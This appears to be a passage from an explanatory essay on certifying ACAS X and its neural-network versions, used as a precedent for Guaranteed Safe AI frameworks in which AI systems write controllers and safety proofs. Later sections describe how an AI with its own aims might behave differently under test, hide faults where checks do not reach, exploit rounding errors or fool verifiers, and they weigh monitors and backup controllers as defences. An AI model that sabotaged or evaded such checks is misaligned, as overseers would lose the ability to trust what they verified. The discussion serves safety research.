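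If regulators required airlines to install the current version before the altitude limits were settled, and RTCA then changed the standard, airlines would have to update thousands of aircraft a second time. But waiting for the revision gives manufacturers another reason to postpone a product they have already put off for eight years.

### What would a neural network have to pass?

An optimiser calculated the ACAS X table from a model that people wrote, not from training data, and the equipment does not learn during flight. Regulators could therefore treat the table as ordinary data under DO-178C. The NTSB's final report attributes "machine learning-based algorithms" to ACAS X, as news reports often do, but this description is misleading.

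DO-178C is a poor fit for a neural network trained to imitate the table. The standard calls for developers to trace each piece of code to a requirement, but no single weight corresponds to one. Testing every branch is even less informative than it is for a table, because the network's code is mostly repeated multiplication and addition, and one input runs nearly all of it. Developers also can't check the weights against published values, as they can with the table's entries.

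Regulators and industry have been developing rules to fill this gap. EASA has issued guidance on machine learning in stages, including a concept paper in 2024 and another document in June 2026. In the 2024 paper, EASA asks developers to define the range of conditions in which a network will operate, show that the training data cover that range, and show that the network behaves acceptably on inputs that were not in those data. It also asks for evidence that small changes to the inputs do not cause unacceptable changes in the output.

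The ACAS Xu networks have an advantage here over image-recognition networks because they have five inputs with known limits, the table supplies the right answer at every grid point, and verifiers can check the space between those points. Stability would be harder to show because a tiny change in the inputs is supposed to change the advice at the boundary between two advisories, and developers would have to distinguish those changes from mistakes.

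EASA's scheme also classifies systems by how much authority they have. A network that advised a pilot would probably fall into a lower level than one that automatically flew a small drone away from danger, and would need less evidence about how people supervise it.

SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard, AS6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for conventional software. It focuses on models that finish training before they enter service. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance similarly distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. The ACAS Xu networks are learned systems, so engineers can test and approve a specific version.

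These machine learning rules would apply in addition to the existing ones. A network would still have to coordinate with other aircraft exactly as the standard prescribes, and its manufacturer would have to show that it performs as well as the table. A safety net would make that easier to show. The machine learning rules probably wouldn't apply to a binary decision diagram, because it is conventional code.

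## How far does the case carry over to controllers written by AI?

With ACAS X, one program works out the advice in advance, and separate equipment uses it in flight. Some AI safety researchers want to use capable AI systems in a similar way. For example, people would have an AI system design a controller for a power grid, rather than run the grid directly, and supply evidence that the controller is safe. They would switch the controller on only if the evidence passed a check.

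*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general framework for giving AI systems safety guarantees. It argues that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss a serious fault and the system might behave differently when it detects a test. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its restrictions within a day.

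### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three parts:

- The **world model** describes what could happen after each action. For every state and action, it gives a probability distribution over next states, or a set of distributions if the modellers don't want to commit to one.
- The **safety specification** gives a policy a score between 0 and 1, relative to the world model.
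- The **verifier** calculates or estimates that score.

For collision avoidance, the score could be the probability that an encounter ends without a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Suppose regulators require a score of at least 0.999. A policy passes if a sound verifier shows that its score is between 0.9995 and 1. It fails if the verifier can only show that the score is between 0.99 and 1, even if the true score is 0.9999.

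Finding a proof may be extremely hard, but checking one is much easier, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do it. People therefore need to understand the checker, the world model and the specification, but not the proof, the AI system or how its developers trained it.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades the world model, the safety specification and the verifier by how much safety each would provide. Verifiers run from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. The paper considers level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee, because it requires a known limit on how much the verifier has left unchecked. ARIA, the British research agency that runs the Safeguarded AI programme, aims for levels 7 to 9. At level 7, which is below that minimum, the verifier's estimate is certain to become correct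 only with unlimited computing time.

### How ACAS X fits

Dalrymple and colleagues mention aeroplane controllers as a case where engineers can write the world model by hand. Nora Ammann, another co-author of the framework, lists passenger aviation among its current or near-future uses in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Neither passage names ACAS X, so the match below is an inference from the definitions.

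| Part | Closest equivalent in ACAS X | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The Markov decision process, with random accelerations and pilot delays | Engineers tested the table on different encounter models, and the proofs about it assume straight flight |
| Safety specification | The definition of an NMAC, and the aim of doing at least as well as TCAS II | The optimiser minimised costs that trade collisions against alerts |
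| Verifier | Simulations of millions of encounters | Simulation estimates the risk but does not prove a limit on it |

The world model seems to belong at level 3 of 5, which requires that human experts have fully audited it. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics, and no such proof exists for the assumption that intruders accelerate at random.

The ACAS X costs would make a poor safety specification. Dalrymple and colleagues want a specification that a system can satisfy completely, leaving nothing to gain from further optimisation. The ACAS X optimiser always chooses the policy with the lower total cost, however safe the alternative already is.

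The gap is widest for the verifier. Random simulation resembles level 3, which covers randomised tests built from a template. Adaptive stress testing resembles level 4, because the program chooses new tests based on the system's responses to earlier ones. The proofs by Jeannin and colleagues are more rigorous, but they revealed billions of states where the table's advice failed the criterion. So by the framework's standard, the approved ACAS Xa does not have a strong guarantee.

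VerticalCAS, the simplified research system, is a closer fit. Its 2019 proof assumed limits on how the aircraft accelerate and used a sound verifier to show that no NMAC would occur. But regulators have never considered its networks for use on aircraft. VerticalCAS is therefore a precedent for proving a computed policy safe but not for approving one, while ACAS X is a precedent only for approval.

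### What the precedent supports

The best reason to treat ACAS X as a precedent is that outsiders could examine a finished product. The table does not change in flight, so researchers at Carnegie Mellon and analysts in Europe could find faults in it without repeating the optimisation. The researchers who proved the safe regions correct suggested in 2015 that others could reuse their approach for systems designed by machine learning.

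ACAS X less clearly shows that people can do without trusting the optimiser. In 2010 Kochenderfer and colleagues warned that engineers might not be able to understand the optimised logic directly, so the safety community would need confidence in the methods that produced it, as well as in simulations and flight tests. Those methods had about 50 years of theory and practice behind them, whereas an AI system that invents a controller by unknown means has no such record.

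In principle, however, anyone with the model and costs can check the table without trusting the program that computed it. They can put each entry back into the Bellman equation and see whether the two sides match. If every entry passes, the table is optimal for the grid version of the model, whoever or whatever produced it. This takes about as long as computing the table. (It is an inference from the mathematics, not a procedure that the ACAS X standards describe.)

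Another option is to give the optimiser less freedom. Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone (2016), in *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, wrote that regulators are often wary of directly optimised systems, "sometimes rightly". They noted that even the successful replacement for TCAS needed expensive new validation tools. They started instead with a simple hand-written rule that chooses the heading closest to the destination that keeps the aircraft at least a distance D from the intruder, assuming the intruder flies straight. A large fixed D is safe but causes many needless detours, so they used dynamic programming to choose D for each situation. In their simulations, this improved both safety and efficiency.

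Sunberg and colleagues argue that regulators who trust the rule for a range of distances should also trust the optimised version. But regulators would have to certify the rule for changing values of D too, because a rule that is safe for every fixed D could still fail if D changes every second. Similarly, two turns that would each avoid a collision can fail when a network alternates between them.

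### Where the comparison breaks down

ACAS X addresses a small problem. The vertical table describes an encounter with five variables, the motion of aircraft is well understood, and there are only a few possible advisories. By contrast, one of the examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a medical diagnosis system, whose world model would have to cover human physiology and disease. ACAS Xa also leaves the action to a pilot, who can ignore the advice if it looks wrong, whereas many AI-written controllers would act automatically.

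Experts also had a long time to review ACAS X. Ten years passed between the first conceptual work and the standard, but computing a prototype table took minutes, so a faster designer would have saved little of that time. Dalrymple and colleagues expect verification to take less work over time because people can reuse a world model and specification for later systems. ACAS X partly supports this. Researchers could compare successive tables with the same safe regions, but the unmanned version needed a different model and its own standard.

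The most important difference is that the ACAS X optimiser had no aims of its own. It exploited gaps in its instructions, as the repeated reversals in the first table showed, but it could not conceal a fault or guess which cases engineers would test. A capable AI system with aims of its own might do both.

Such a system could put a fault anywhere the checks do not cover, such as between grid points. It could also exploit rounding errors, an attack that Isac and colleagues warned about. Other researchers have built networks that detect how the computer running them does its arithmetic, and used them to fool every verifier they tested. The ACAS X review process was designed to find mistakes, so its success is weak evidence of how well it would find sabotage.

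As a defence, Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the AI system's answer is the only correct one. The system can then either give that answer or decline, so it has at most one bit of influence. The ACAS X table almost meets this condition, because the model and costs determine every entry except for the choice between equally good advisories. A neural network does not, because vast numbers of networks could satisfy the same safety specification, and an AI system could choose among them for its own reasons. When uniqueness is too hard to prove, Ammann suggests limiting how much information that choice can carry. For a controller, the simplest way to do this may be to ask the AI system for a model and costs that people can read, then compute the table from them with ordinary software. People would still have to check the model and costs for faults.

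### Do proofs about models reach the physical world?

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* raises a more general objection. A proof applies to a mathematical description, and Dickson argues that descriptions of the physical world will always be simplified and uncertain. For example, engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but their proof did not cover the landing, or even the possibility of a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson adds that a useful model would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions, and that it is hard to confirm that a physical machine matches the one in the proof.

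Supporters of the framework accept that every proof depends on a model. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* gives the example of proving that a car will not crash if Newtonian physics is correct, without trying to prove Newtonian physics. Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson that the framework does not guarantee a failure rate of zero, because a specification can allow a small probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

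They also show how to include doubts about the model. If a policy is proved safe for n steps, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, the policy is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a 40-second encounter with one decision per second, an ε of one in a thousand guarantees only a 96 per cent chance of avoiding an NMAC. To guarantee fewer than one NMAC in 10,000 encounters, ε would have to be about 2.5 in a million. The real system may be much safer than the guarantee, but even a perfect proof gives little assurance without very strong evidence for the model.

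Ammann's main reply is that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Guarantees based on such a model carry over to the real world as long as its limits hold. The VerticalCAS proof used this kind of model, which allowed the ownship's acceleration to vary within set limits.

The same research shows how difficult this is. The proof failed when the researchers widened those limits slightly, and they could not extend the HorizontalCAS proof to cover errors in the intruder's position. Ammann is right that a model does not have to be exact, but even for two aircraft, limits wide enough to be realistic can make a proof impossible.

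Ammann also recommends monitoring the system in use, with a simpler backup controller that can take over. The advanced controller stays in charge only while the backup could still bring the system to safety, so the verifier only has to check a few steps ahead. Jeannin and colleagues use much the same idea in their "safeable" advisories, where an advisory is acceptable if a later one can still prevent an NMAC. A backup controller suits a system that cannot switch itself off, such as an aircraft in flight, but the monitor has to detect the problem while there is still time to recover.

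As for Dickson's question about the machine, Ammann suggests using cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware to tie a proof to a particular system. ACAS X manufacturers can already compare the onboard table with the published one, but this does not show that the sensors work.

The two sides disagree most about how many problems resemble collision avoidance. Ammann says that the framework best suits fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and does not recommend it for chatbots. But she also hopes to prove that a DNA sequence cannot produce a virus that infects people. Dickson thinks this would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann answers that it would be enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell, though this would also reject some useful gene therapies. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*,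 Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that proposals involving detailed biology would need something like a thousand years of progress. ACAS X cannot settle this disagreement, because its developers began with a problem whose physics they already understood.

### AI systems that write the controller and the proof

AI systems have begun to produce controllers together with proofs that they are safe, mostly in the form of barrier certificates. A barrier certificate is a function that is negative wherever the system may start, positive wherever it is unsafe, and never increases as the system moves. If such a function exists, the system can never reach an unsafe state.

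Suppose x measures how far a machine is from its proper setting. It starts with x between −1 and 1, and is unsafe if x reaches 2 or −2. Left alone, it drifts away at a rate equal to x, and a controller can add a correction u. An AI system might propose

u = −2x and B = x² − 2

At the start, B is at most −1, and in the unsafe region it is at least 2. Its rate of change is 2x(x + u) = −2x², which is never positive, so the controller is safe for all time. If the AI system had proposed the weaker correction u = −x/2, the rate would be x², and the checker would reject the certificate. Neither result depends on where the proposal came from.

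*BarrierBench* (2025) describes a method that uses a language model to propose certificates and checks them with an SMT solver, a program that decides logical and arithmetical statements. The method can also produce the controller and certificate together, which makes it a small working example of the proposal. In *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026), Ren and Zhao trained a language model specifically to write certificates. It succeeded more often and was more efficient than existing numerical and neural methods.

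Other researchers have made the checking more rigorous. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) releases a control theory library for Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small core program rechecks each certificate and repeats the check whenever the system changes. *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses both SMT solvers and Lean to check certificates written by a language model.

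AI systems can already write proofs about ordinary software on a large scale. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), AI agents produced about 5,100 theorems with 125,000 lines of proof. The longest proof was about 1,100 lines. Researchers found the proofs wordier than human ones, and Lean caught most of the agents' errors. Cryptographic code is easier to specify than collision avoidance because it has no intruding aircraft or pilot to model.

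These results weaken the objection that proofs are too laborious to write, but Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs. He expected the model and the specification to be harder. In a barrier certificate problem, people supply the equations of motion and the unsafe region, so success there does not show that an AI system can supply them reliably. The early ACAS X model, for example, left out parallel approaches, and no proof based on that model could have revealed the omission.

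Ammann expects AI to help with modelling too, by suggesting parts of a model and finding surprising cases for people to examine, but opposes automating it fully. Otherwise the AI system could introduce an error into the model that the proof depends on. The same caution seems sensible for the checker. An AI agent has already written Vibecheck, one of the best verifiers for the ACAS Xu networks, so one AI system could soon write a controller, its proof and the program that checks it. If people relied on that program alone, they would again be trusting the AI system.
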